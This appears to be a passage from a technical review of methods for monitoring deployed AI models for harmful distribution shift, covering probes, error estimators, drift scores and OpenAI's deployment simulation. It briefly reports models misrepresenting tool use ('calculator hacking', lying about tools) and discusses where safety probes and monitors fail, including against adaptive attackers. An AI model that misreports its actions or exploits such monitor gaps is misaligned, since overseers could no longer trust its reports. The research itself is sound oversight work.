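In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas build a monitor whose null hypothesis is that the live error rate exceeds the reference rate by no more than a tolerance ε. The monitor applies the confidence-sequence alarm rule described earlier to labelled cases. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on the live error rate exceeds *U* + ε, where *U* is the upper bound on the reference error rate. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for every kind of shift and every loss with a known maximum, provided the labelled cases are independent.

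Suppose staff judge a random stream of the chat assistant's live answers. The evaluation found no harmful answers in 3,000 prompts, so *U* is 0.12% at 97.5% confidence. Adding a margin of 0.1 percentage points puts the alarm level at 0.22%. If 4% of live answers are harmful from the start, a good betting strategy raises an alarm after about 60 judged answers on average. If 0.3% are harmful, it needs about 30,000, because that rate is only slightly above the alarm level.

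The choice of bound matters too. Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for the low variance of rare outcomes, gives a *U* of 2.5% for the same 3,000 prompts. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that tests using variance-adaptive bounds detected harmful shifts more often and with fewer labels.

When the live distribution may keep changing, the monitor tests the average error rate since launch, so it is slow to detect late shifts. If staff have already judged 20,000 answers while the harmful rate was 0.05%, and a new trick then raises the rate to 4%, the true average passes 0.22% only after about 900 more judged answers. One remedy is to start a new monitor at every step and raise an alarm when any of them does, but this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. With a 5% level for each monitor, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 20 steps, so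 the operator has to choose a much stricter level. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection scheme to the same problem, and its expected delay is shorter for larger rises in the error rate.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their monitor on image classifiers. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, fed it distorted ones, and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points of error. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently trigger the monitor. Slightly shifting and deforming them did, although this looks like the mildest of the three distortions, so an operator who ranked the distortions by appearance would have ranked them wrongly. A second experiment added three levels of artificial fog to colour photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

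They also ran a rank-based betting test, which looks for any departure from a stable stream, on a score that used the true labels. The data drifted slowly in two simulations, with little effect on accuracy in one and a substantial drop in the other. The betting test behaved much the same in both. Using labels is therefore not enough to separate harmful from harmless drift if the null hypothesis is still that nothing has changed.

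### Replacing labels with an error estimator

A bank can't use this monitor to check its loan predictions promptly, because it learns only months later who defaulted. Amoukou and colleagues replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts the first model's error from the input. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the error estimator on labelled data.
2. On separate labelled reference data, choose a threshold for the true error and another for the estimated error, so that most of the inputs above the second threshold are also above the first.
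3. Flag every live input whose estimated error is above its threshold.
4. Raise an alarm when the share of flagged inputs is too high to be consistent with the reference error rate plus a tolerance.

The estimator only has to give higher values to inputs on which the model does badly, and doesn't have to predict the size of an error accurately. Amoukou and colleagues note that any number correlated with error could replace it, so the operator of the chat assistant could use a probe on the activations.

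The guarantee against false alarms depends on an assumption about false discoveries, which here are inputs that the estimator flags although the true error is low. Their share of live traffic, averaged since launch, must not exceed their share of the reference data. It then follows that

live share with high error ≥ live share flagged − reference share flagged with low error

Suppose a probe flags 1% of reference requests, and the assistant answers nearly all of these harmlessly. Later the probe flags 5% of live requests. Under the assumption, about 4% of live answers must be harmful. But if the increase came from the launch in Brazil, and the probe misclassifies some ordinary Portuguese requests as dangerous, the harmful rate may not have changed. The operator can't tell these cases apart without judging some answers.

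In Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, the assumption held about half the time. When it failed, the excess was small, often less than one percentage point. An excess of one point is tolerable for a model that is wrong on a tenth of its inputs, but it is ten times the chat assistant's margin.

The assumption also doesn't cover harmful answers that the estimator fails to flag. If the law changes, an estimator that sees only the question gives the same score as before, so this monitor, like a test on activations, cannot detect concept shift.

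### Results without live labels

Amoukou and colleagues created shifts in four tabular datasets, including house prices and credit risk. They removed most of the examples of one kind, such as 80% of those above the median on some feature, trained random forests on the rest, and then gradually added the removed examples to the live stream. The error estimators were poor, with an R² below 0.3. Even so, at most about a fifth of the flagged reference inputs had low errors. In the live stream, this share was nearly always below a quarter but sometimes reached 40%.

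The monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which feeds the estimated errors into Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These figures exaggerate the difference, because each version counted a shift as harmful if that same version raised an alarm when given the true errors. Of 7,273 shifts, 2,971 were harmful by the monitor's definition and 1,218 by the simpler version's. When harmful shifts are more common, a smaller share of alarms will be false even if the detector is no better.

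The team then trained a model on one state's US census data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and ran it on other states and years. Here both versions of the monitor counted any increase in the model's error as harm. The new version detected 48% of the harmful shifts, with 1.9% of its alarms false, while the simpler version detected 1%. This is better evidence for the method because nobody constructed the shifts, but the new version still missed about half of the harmful ones.

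These results come from the more sensitive of two alarm rules. The stricter rule's guarantee covers the total share of high errors, but that rule had much less power and detected no shifts in the house-price data. The sensitive rule's guarantee covers only the share of inputs that are both flagged and high in error. If the estimator flags more of the high-error inputs after a shift, that share rises even though the model makes no more mistakes than before.

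Amoukou and colleagues compared their monitor with Detectron, a method Ginsberg and co-authors published in 2022. Detectron trains a new classifier to match the deployed model on the training data while disagreeing with it on live data. If such a classifier is easy to find, the training data don't determine the right answers on live inputs, which Detectron treats as a sign of harm. On health survey data with 8,593 live examples, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues' monitor detected 74% of harmful shifts, and 4% of its alarms were false.

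One reason for the false alarms is that a deployed model can be entirely right on new inputs where another classifier could disagree with it. That doesn't explain why Detectron also raised 1,126 alarms in 1,700 batches of 100 examples with no shift. A method designed as a statistical test should rarely raise alarms when there is no shift, so the setup may not have suited Detectron. The developers of the competing monitor also ran the comparison.

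### A few labels and many predictions

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid the assumption about false discoveries by keeping a small stream of labels. A second model predicts the outcome of every case, and the labelled cases reveal how far its predictions are off. The estimate of the live error rate is

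labelled error rate + η · (predicted rate on unlabelled cases − predicted rate on labelled cases)

where η sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions.

For example, staff judge 1,000 of the assistant's answers and find 1.3% harmful. A grader model flags 2.8% of the same answers and 3.0% of 15,000 others. With η at 1, the estimate is 1.3% + 3.0% − 2.8% = 1.5%. The grader flags more than twice as many answers as the staff do, but this affects both of its rates and cancels out. The estimate is correct on average however bad the grader is, as long as the judged answers are a random sample of the same traffic.

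Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas and prove the same kind of limit on false alarms. They choose η from earlier data, according to how closely the predictions follow the labels. If the predictions are useless, η is close to zero and the monitor uses the labels alone. Relying on predictions also widens the range of a single estimate, which with η at 1 runs from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. This wider range widens the confidence bounds, so the predictions help only if they reduce the variance enough to make up for it.

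One of their experiments monitored a language model with 2 billion parameters as it answered questions from public benchmarks. At each step the monitor received one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. After step 200 the team added questions that the model couldn't answer, and its average error rate since the start passed the limit at step 280. The monitor that used only labels raised an alarm at around step 530, about 250 labels later. The prediction-powered monitor needed about 30 fewer labels, raising its alarm at around step 500. Better graders led to earlier alarms, with an average of step 509 for the weakest of five graders and step 450 for the strongest, GPT-4.1.

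The saving is modest, and the team allowed a total false alarm rate of 25% in these experiments, much more than most operators would accept. More importantly, a bad predictor reduces the test's power but doesn't produce extra false alarms. An operator could use an activation probe as the predictor with the same protection against extra false alarms. Zhang and colleagues did not test this; their predictors were other models or, in one image experiment, the deployed classifier's own confidence.

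### Testing whether a model is still suitable

For the monitors described so far, the null hypothesis is that the error rate is acceptable, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that it is. In *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025), the null hypothesis is instead that a classifier's accuracy on a user's data is lower than its test accuracy by more than a margin *m*. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the filter labels the model suitable. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive". The test is a one-sided version of an equivalence test.

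The filter needs no labels from the user. It takes twelve numbers from the classifier's output, such as its highest class probability and the gap between its two highest scores. A logistic regression, trained on labelled data from before release, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the prediction is correct. The average of these probabilities estimates the accuracy on a dataset, and a *t*-test compares the estimates for the test data and the user data.

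This works only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that the average estimated probability matches the true accuracy, on both datasets. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. The classifier's accuracy is 85% on the test data, where the filter estimates 84%, and 78% on the user's data, where it estimates 82%. The estimated fall is 2 points and the true fall is 7, so with enough data the filter will wrongly declare the model suitable. Pouget and colleagues correct for this by changing the margin to

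m′ = m + Δ(test) − Δ(user)

where Δ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. In the example, *m*′ is 5 − 1 − 4 = 0, and the filter no longer calls the model suitable.

Finding Δ(user) requires labelling some of the user's data. Pouget and colleagues recommend collecting a small labelled sample from time to time. They state that the filter has no guarantee without known calibration errors, which is consistent with the impossibility results for unlabelled data. A small sample isn't enough for an operator with a margin of 0.1 percentage points. Measuring Δ(user) that precisely takes about as many labels as measuring the live error rate, unless the estimates closely track the true outcomes.

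In their own experiments, they left the margin uncorrected and set it to zero, so a model counted as suitable if it was at least as accurate on the user's data as on the test data. They used satellite images, online comments and microscope images of cells. The user data came from new regions, later years or new laboratory batches. On the satellite images from new settings, the filter declared the model suitable in 1.8% of the cases where it wasn't. It never made this mistake when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. When accuracy was up to 3 points higher on the user's data, it often returned "inconclusive".

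These figures cover nearly 29,000 satellite experiments, but they recombine 46 sets of user data and three trained models, so the number of independent cases is much smaller. The results are still encouraging for classifiers whose accuracy changes by several points. Pouget and colleagues restrict the method to covariate shift, average accuracy and users who supply representative data, so it doesn't suit searching for rare harmful answers, especially when some users are trying to cause them.

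### Reproducing a shift on labelled data

When staff know what changed, they can apply the same change to old labelled data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that read tables of data, such as one that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. It separates shifts caused by a change in the population, such as customers listening less, from shifts caused by a failure in the software that prepares the data, such as entering zero when it can't match customers to their listening records.

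Both causes lower the recorded activity, but customers who have stopped listening are more likely to leave, while customers with missing records are as likely to leave as before. Leest and colleagues tried two existing ways of estimating performance without labels. Importance weighting, which treats the shift as a change in the population, estimated the model's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) with an average error of 0.01 when customers had changed, but 0.16 when the records had failed. Optimal transport, which matches live records to labelled ones and keeps the old labels, had an average error of 0.41 when customers had changed and 0.05 when the records had failed. A two-sample test raises an alarm in both situations and doesn't show which estimate to trust.

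Their method handles the two causes together. It uses logs from the data software to find out what failed, and reproduces the failure on the labelled reference data. It then reweights those data to match the current population, using only variables that the failure didn't affect, and scores the model on the reweighted data. On twelve public datasets with missing values, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 0.026, compared with 0.040 for importance weighting and 0.048 for assuming that nothing had changed.

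The method works only if staff identify the failure and the relation between the reweighting variables and everything else stays the same. In a simulated twelve-week deployment of the subscriber model, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled since the previous week, and nothing the method reproduced accounted for the effect.

Leest and colleagues studied only tabular data, but part of their approach also applies to the chat assistant. Suppose the software that extracts text from uploaded files starts to drop tables. The operator can run stored files through the faulty software, have the assistant answer the requests again, and judge the new answers. This measures the fault's effect directly, without waiting for live labels, if the stored requests include enough files with tables.

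### What each method needs

| Method | Labels from live traffic | Main assumption | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor with labels | Throughout | Labelled cases are independent and representative | Limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm |
| Learned error estimator | None | Flagged inputs with low error are no more common than in the reference | The same, if the assumption holds |
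| Prediction-powered monitor | A few at every step | As for the monitor with labels, and nothing about the predictor | Limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm |
| Suitability filter | None to run, some to correct the margin | Covariate shift with known calibration errors | Limits the chance of wrongly declaring a model suitable |
| Detectron | None | Disagreement between classifiers indicates errors | None about the error rate |
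| Counterfactual testing | None | Staff have identified the fault, and reweighting captures the rest of the shift | None, since it produces an estimate |

Only the suitability filter can, in principle, support the claim that an evaluation result still applies, but its guarantee is also the hardest to believe without labels. An operator who can pay to have answers judged can get similar support from an equivalence test on the judged rate, which doesn't require calibrated estimates.

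### Do error signals in activations survive a shift?

An activation probe could serve as the error estimator or as the predictor in these monitors. It would take little compute to run, but a probe trained on older data is least reliable when traffic changes, which is when a monitor is most useful.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested this on two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then gave a one-word verdict, yes or no, on whether each program was correct. The researchers ran tests on the programs to find out the truth. They then asked how well six signals predicted whether the program was correct, and how well the suitable ones predicted whether the model's verdict was correct:

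- **Confidence:** the probability that the model gives to its verdict, or to "yes".
- **EigenScore:** how far the activations spread out when the model writes several programs for the same problem.
- **Correctness probe:** a logistic regression on the activations at the last token before the verdict.
- **Linear artificial tomography:** the main direction in which activations for passing programs differ from those for failing ones.
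- **Counterfactual simulation:** how strongly part of one program's activations changes the verdict when the researchers copy it into the model's computation for other programs.
- **Value probe:** a logistic regression on that same part of the activations.

The last two methods first have to find the part of the activations that controls the verdict. If *s* and *b* are two programs with activations *h*(*s*) and *h*(*b*), the researchers replace *h*(*b*) with

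h(b) + RRᵀ(h(s) − h(b))

where the columns of *R* span a small subspace. This copies the part of *h*(*s*) that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest of *h*(*b*) alone. They train *R* so that after the replacement the model gives the verdict that belongs to *s*. A probe restricted to this subspace can't use other features that happen to go with correct verdicts in the training data, so it might hold up better when those features change.

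Campos and colleagues found that, for one model and one kind of shift, the value probe kept most of its advantage over confidence. They trained predictors on programs in one of three languages (Python, C++ and Java) and tested them on another. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the value probe's AUC was 0.09 higher than that of confidence, compared with 0.11 higher without a shift. It was also 0.04 higher on average than the best method that didn't use the subspace. For gpt-oss, no method was clearly better than the others. No predictor of verdict correctness transferred reliably for either model between a benchmark of short algorithmic puzzles and one of practical tasks that use software libraries.

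Predictions of whether the program itself was correct transferred better between benchmarks, mostly because the predictors could detect problems the model tends to fail on. They were much worse at picking out the correct program from several for the same problem. This is a serious weakness for choosing a program but a smaller one for monitoring, because monitoring requires the overall error rate, which rises when users bring harder problems.

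A good AUC after a shift isn't enough for a monitor, because the AUC depends only on how the predictor ranks cases within the new data. If a change of language raises every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but more inputs cross the threshold and get flagged. An operator who wants to use a probe as an error estimator therefore has to check how its false-flag rate changes across shifts, as well as its ranking.

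### Gemini probes on long and multi-turn inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for Gemini under conditions closer to deployment. They trained the probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, so the probes detect a property of the request, not an error in the answer. Every test set came from a different distribution than the training data. Some of the differences were large, as the training data contained no long inputs, known jailbreaks or attacks from automated red teaming (a program that searches for prompts that evade the probe).

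Probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones, partly because of how they combine readings from many tokens. An attention probe gives each token a weight proportional to the exponential of a relevance score. If one suspicious token scores 5 and the others score 0, it gets about 60% of the weight among 100 other tokens but only 1.5% among 10,000. Attention probes also flagged too many harmless long inputs. Kramár and colleagues improved accuracy on long inputs by replacing the weighted average with a maximum over tokens, which counts the strongest reading in full however long the input is. Training on long inputs worked about as well but cost over ten times as much.

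Multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks remained difficult. The researchers describe the shift to multi-turn conversations as not fully solved, even though the training data included such conversations. Their best results came from combining a better design with more varied training data. The new probes did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

Such failures affect a monitor that relies on the share of flagged requests. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless short requests and 4% of harmless long ones. When long documents rise from none to 30% of traffic, the share of requests wrongly flagged rises from 1% to about 1.9%. That increase of 0.9 percentage points is nine times the operator's margin, and it would occur even if the assistant answered every request safely.

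In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, sending uncertain cases to a language model reduced such mistakes. The probe decided cases where its score was very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the rest, about 8% of requests. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty, and cost about a fiftieth as much as sending every request to the language model. The operator could use a similar combination to predict which of the assistant's answers are harmful, and have staff judge a small random sample for the prediction-powered estimate. If the predictor then failed on long documents, the monitor would need more judged answers to detect a real rise, but its limit on false alarms would still hold.

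## Observations of real traffic

Most experiments so far used shifts that researchers constructed, or compared benchmarks with user messages. Studies of WildChat, Microsoft's office assistant and ChatGPT follow real requests as they change, and each covers a different part of the procedure. The WildChat study compares the activations of real prompts but doesn't measure whether an evaluation result transfers. Microsoft compares labelled properties of requests instead of activations. OpenAI measures transfer directly but doesn't test activations.

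### Shifts within WildChat

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) took 479,000 English prompts from WildChat, sent between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the prompts in three ways: by time, into 12 consecutive periods of equal size, which they call months; by user, into eight groups based on how early each user appeared and how often the user wrote; and by location, into nine places, such as California, Moscow and Tokyo.

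To measure the shift between two sets of prompts, the researchers ran 1,000 prompts from each through a language model and averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens. They then computed MAUVE, a similarity score that is close to 1 for matching distributions and close to 0 for very different ones. The calculation groups the averaged vectors into clusters and finds the share of each set that falls in each cluster, which gives two distributions, *P* and *Q*. It then measures how far *P* and *Q* each are from the mixture λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*, and rescales these distances so that zero becomes 1. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the rescaled distances trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it.

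Seegmiller and Preum also tested whether the shifts hurt performance. For each of 192 combinations, they fine-tuned one model on prompts from one group, such as users in Tokyo, and a second on prompts from the group used for evaluation, such as users in California. Both models answered 100 new prompts from the evaluation group, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives averages, and its last three columns count results for the model trained on shifted data.

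| Comparison | MAUVE | Perplexity | Loses | Wins | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.0100 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User groups | 0.61 | 0.0075 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Places | 0.05 | 0.0186 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random splits | 0.96 | 0.0086 | – | – | – |

The random splits show how much MAUVE varies by chance. Its standard deviation across 72 splits was only 0.01, so a typical shift of any of the three kinds would trigger an alarm whose threshold was set from these splits. Real prompts shift, and comparing activations from 1,000 prompts on each side detects the shift.

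### Shift size and loss rates

The size of a shift predicted the loss rate poorly. User groups differed least as measured by MAUVE, but their loss rate was about twice that of the comparisons over time. It was almost equal to the loss rate for comparisons between places, where a MAUVE close to zero indicated a large difference.

Much of this probably comes from which models were compared. When the evaluation prompts came from month 5, the matching model had trained on a random sample from months 0 to 5, so only about a sixth of its data came from month 5. When the other model had trained on months 0 to 2, half of the matching model's data came from those months too. For user groups and places, the matching model had trained entirely on the group or place in the evaluation, which gave it a much larger advantage.

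A few heavy users may have increased that advantage. Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of prompts and found that frequent users tended to reuse templates. They had removed exact duplicates, but close variants of a template could still appear in both the training and evaluation data. Their example prompts from particular places suggest the same problem. Two typical prompts from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports, and two from Massachusetts ask for detailed stories. If one or two people wrote most of the prompts from each state, the MAUVE of 0.05 partly measures their habits. Language may also contribute, since one of the Paris examples is in French even though they had kept only prompts classified as English.

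Within each kind of comparison, the size of the shift was more informative. As the gap between training and evaluation months grew, MAUVE fell and the loss rate rose. A model trained on prompts from Tokyo and evaluated on prompts from California lost 77% of the time, less than the average of 88% for places. The MAUVE for this pair was 0.54, but that was also the average for the time comparisons, where the loss rate was 44%, so an operator who read only the MAUVE score could not have told these cases apart.

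### Why perplexity barely changed

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and is lower when the text is easier to predict. Seegmiller and Preum computed it for the evaluation prompts with the model they had fine-tuned on shifted prompts. It rose only slightly over time, and was lower for user groups than for random splits. The only large increase was in the comparison of places, where perplexity was about twice the value for random splits. The values in the table must be on a different scale, because perplexity as usually defined can't be below 1.

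They suggest that pretraining explains this. A base model has been trained on so much text that it usually predicts prompts from an unfamiliar group of users well, whichever prompts it was later trained on. The model may predict a request well and still answer it worse than a model trained on similar requests.

Averaging is another likely reason that perplexity misses changes in traffic. Suppose half of the prompts are about cooking and half about programming, and the model predicts both equally well. If programming prompts replace all the cooking prompts, the total variation distance between the old and new prompt distributions is 0.5, but the average perplexity stays the same. Templated prompts can even lower perplexity, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Activation vectors would still differ between the cooking and programming prompts.

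### What the loss rates leave open

A loss rate of 88% measures how much a model would gain from training on matching data, so it doesn't show that an evaluation result failed to transfer. Suppose an assistant scores 4.0 out of 5 on both its evaluation prompts and new users' prompts, while a retrained model scores 4.2 on the new prompts by doing slightly better on almost every one. The assistant loses nearly every comparison, even though its evaluation result transfers exactly. If the new prompts were harder for both models, the assistant's score could fall to 3.0 without its loss rate rising.

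The researchers don't report the scores needed to measure transfer, which would come from testing the same model on prompts like those it trained on and on the shifted ones, using a scale that doesn't depend on an opponent. They also don't report loss rates for pairs of models trained on random splits. Two such models should win equally often, so this control would have revealed any tendency of the judge to prefer the first or second answer. They did instruct the judge to ignore the order of the answers.

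The data also exclude conversations flagged as toxic in WildChat, so the study can't show how a shift would affect the rate of harmful answers. It is still evidence that prompts shift and that matching training data help.

### Comparing labels instead of activations

An operator may not be allowed to examine the requests at all. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications via Proxy* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Microsoft, where privacy rules keep users' queries, the system's answers and the users' documents inside the production environment. Developers often can't read any real traffic, so they don't know whether their evaluation sets resemble it. Exporting activation vectors might not solve this, because the vectors can encode details of the text.

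ProxyDrift describes each request by 21 properties. A language model inside the protected environment assigns 17 of them, including the user's intent, the subject, the tone and the desired type of document. Software measures the other four directly: the number of characters and words, the language and the types of attached files. Only the labels leave the environment. Microsoft uses the system in office software with hundreds of millions of users.

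For each property, Levit and colleagues compare the shares of each label in production, *P*, with those in the evaluation set, *O*. They use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no labels in common. To make the distance easier to interpret, they repeatedly shuffle the evaluation shares among the labels and compute

alignment = max(0, 1 − distance / average distance after shuffling)

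Suppose 70% of real requests are for text documents, 20% for presentations and 10% for spreadsheets, while the evaluation set has 50%, 30% and 20%. The distance is 0.178 and the average over all shuffles is 0.343, so the alignment is 0.48. Levit and colleagues call scores below one third bad and scores of at least two thirds good.

Unlike a permutation test, which shuffles requests between the samples, shuffling the shares gives no false alarm rate and ignores sample size. An alignment of 0.48 describes how similar the two sets are, but the operator needs a separate test to tell whether a small drop is due to chance.

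The overall score is a weighted average over the properties. Experts set higher weights for properties that matter more to quality, so a change in intent counts for more than a change in formality. The formula also gives less weight to properties that repeat information already counted. For example, if the character count fully determines the word count, the word count keeps only a fifth of its weight. A standard test on activations has no such weights, so it can flag a change of tone as readily as a change of task.

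Levit and colleagues compared a week of production traffic from April 2026 with three evaluation sets for Excel file creation. The set developers assembled by hand scored 0.284 for similarity to production, while two synthetic sets of about 1,000 requests scored 0.897 and 0.917. The synthetic sets scored high partly because the team generated them to match the same production shares used to compute the score. Like KS tests on separate coordinates, the score can miss changes in how properties occur together, because it compares one property at a time.

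The quality scores are more informative. A language model graded the assistant's work from 1 to 5, and accuracy averaged 4.29 on the hand-made set but 3.71 on a synthetic set. Reliability fell from 3.85 to 3.44. Levit and colleagues conclude that the hand-made set made the assistant look better than it was. That is plausible, but they did not measure accuracy on live requests, and synthetic requests might be harder for reasons unrelated to users.

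The team tested whether the synthetic requests read like real ones. Another language model sorted 100 of each and was right 54% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. But a classifier with a true accuracy of 54% would need about 960 requests to beat chance reliably, so a test on 200 could easily miss a small difference. When the team told the model what to look for, such as very polished grammar, its accuracy rose to 65%, which is far too high to be chance.

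### Properties and user feedback

Labels can also show which changes are likely to matter. Levit and colleagues used 5,293 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and measured how much each property improved predictions of the rating on held-out data. Seven properties consistently improved the predictions: sentiment, intent, emotion, subject, desired creativity, formality and number of words. Most of the others made almost no difference.

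Some individual labels were strongly related to the ratings. When a request expressed frustration, 93% of the ratings were negative. Requests for summaries got a thumbs-up 51% of the time, compared with 27% overall. (Elsewhere the paper gives 70.5% for this set, apparently because the figures for two sets were switched.) The direction of cause is uncertain, since bad earlier answers may have caused the frustration. Users who give ratings may also differ from those who don't.

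The properties helped developers find a fault in a separate tool that answers questions about Excel files. Questions that depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell formatting got somewhat more negative ratings than others, though the differences were small and most could be due to chance. The developers found that the software left out some of this information to save space when it passed spreadsheets to the model. After they restored it, the tool gave satisfactory answers in eight of 20 sampled cases that had failed before. A test on activations might have detected the same kinds of question, but it would have returned a coordinate or a score rather than a readable label such as "formula".

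### Forecasts from replayed conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation comes closest to a direct measurement of transfer. Williams and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in conversations with an older one, then compared how often it misbehaved with how often it did so in real use after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They left out business customers, API requests and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts can't reveal a problem like the one in the running example, where long uploaded documents lead to harmful answers.

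The comparison was with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's evaluation set of real requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Rates of unsafe replies on this set are far from those in live traffic. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe reply to 21% of the challenging prompts about harassment, while graders found harassment in only 0.063% of its live replies, about one in 1,600. The set might still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one.

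In 13 cases, the live rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between successive models. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts missed involved support for extremism, which no model had produced on the test prompts, so the score stayed at zero while the live rate changed. The simulation was right in five cases where Challenging Prompts was wrong, and never the other way round. If the methods were equally good and the cases independent, all five would favour the simulation about 3% of the time.

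For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories than a simpler forecast that kept every rate as it was for GPT-5.2, but it was not more accurate on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8. An operator usually doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much.

Whether a forecast counts as transferring depends on how the operator states the margin. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21 but by only 0.03 percentage points, well within the operator's margin of 0.1 points. Only one of the 20 forecasts missed by more than that margin. It predicted 127 fabricated facts per 100,000, and the live rate was 322. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts would also have produced only one such miss, for lying about tools, which rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000. A margin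 in percentage points suits common failures, but for rare and serious ones the operator needs a ratio or a much smaller margin.

Researchers can also use the simulation to look for new kinds of failure, within limits. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 live replies from GPT-5.4 and found no new kinds. They assumed that they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. A failure that occurs in 2.9 of every 100,000 replies would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. Much rarer failures remain possible. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

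### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can fail because users' conversations changed or because the replay environment differed from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 a second time after its release, now in conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. That gives three rates for each behaviour:

- **Forecast:** GPT-5.4 replayed in conversations with GPT-5.2.
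- **Second replay:** GPT-5.4 replayed in conversations with GPT-5.4.
- **Live rate:** GPT-5.4's real replies.

The forecast and the second replay use the same model and environment, so only the conversations differ. Between the second replay and the live rate, the conversations come from the same traffic and only the environment differs. The total error is the product of the two:

live rate / forecast = (second replay / forecast) × (live rate / second replay)

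For calculator hacking, the total factor is 35.2/1.7, or about 21. Across all 20 categories, changes in the conversations accounted for a factor of at most about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the production version, which they have since corrected.

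The two errors can also cancel: if a change in conversations doubles a rate and a flaw in the environment halves it, the forecast looks perfect although both parts were wrong. The researchers also measured the effect of the conversations inside the imperfect environment. This could have affected the measurement for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. If the replayed browser rarely gave the model a chance to do this, new conversations that encourage the behaviour might have had little effect in the replay but a larger one in real use. The factor of 2.5 is therefore a good estimate for ordinary chat failures but less certain for failures that involve tools.

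### What a test on activations could have detected

If OpenAI had run both sets of conversations through GPT-5.4 and compared the vectors at the end of the user's message, the test would very likely have raised an alarm. With 200,000 conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and 700,000 from the GPT-5.4 period, the KS threshold, corrected for 4,096 coordinates, would be about 0.006 if the conversations were independent. A new kind of request that made up 1% of traffic could push the KS statistic above this threshold. The alarm would have correctly indicated a change in traffic, but that change was the smaller source of error.

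The test would have missed the larger source because the model uses its tools only after the user's message. The vectors would have had the same distribution in the second replay and the live service unless the environments also differed in something the model reads earlier, such as its instructions or tool descriptions.

Later tokens carry more information about the environment, because once a tool returns a result, the activations that follow depend on it. A two-sample test on vectors from the end of the reply could therefore detect a replayed browser that behaves differently from the real one.

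Williams and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They took about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used an AI agent, and replayed the last turn of each with another language model imitating the tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then read the real and replayed versions of a turn and picked which was real. It was right 88.4% of the time with the simplest imitation. Its accuracy fell to 50.5%, about the same as guessing, when the imitator was given the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. Replaying GPT-5.4 with these improved tools also gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

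A developer can first use a test on later tokens to find and repair differences between the evaluation environment and the real one, and then rely more on the rates measured in evaluation. The developer has to use the same model in both environments, because later tokens include the model's own words, and any difference in style between models would trigger the test.

A test on later tokens would still have trouble detecting rare misbehaviour itself. The forecast and live rates of calculator hacking differ by 33.5 per 100,000 replies. If nothing else changed and one coordinate separated those replies perfectly, each sample would need about 33 million vectors for the KS threshold to fall to this difference. A grader checking 100,000 live replies would find about 35 cases, compared with the two implied by the forecast. The activation test could have helped only if the faulty environment changed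 many replies in a way that also affected the few that went wrong.

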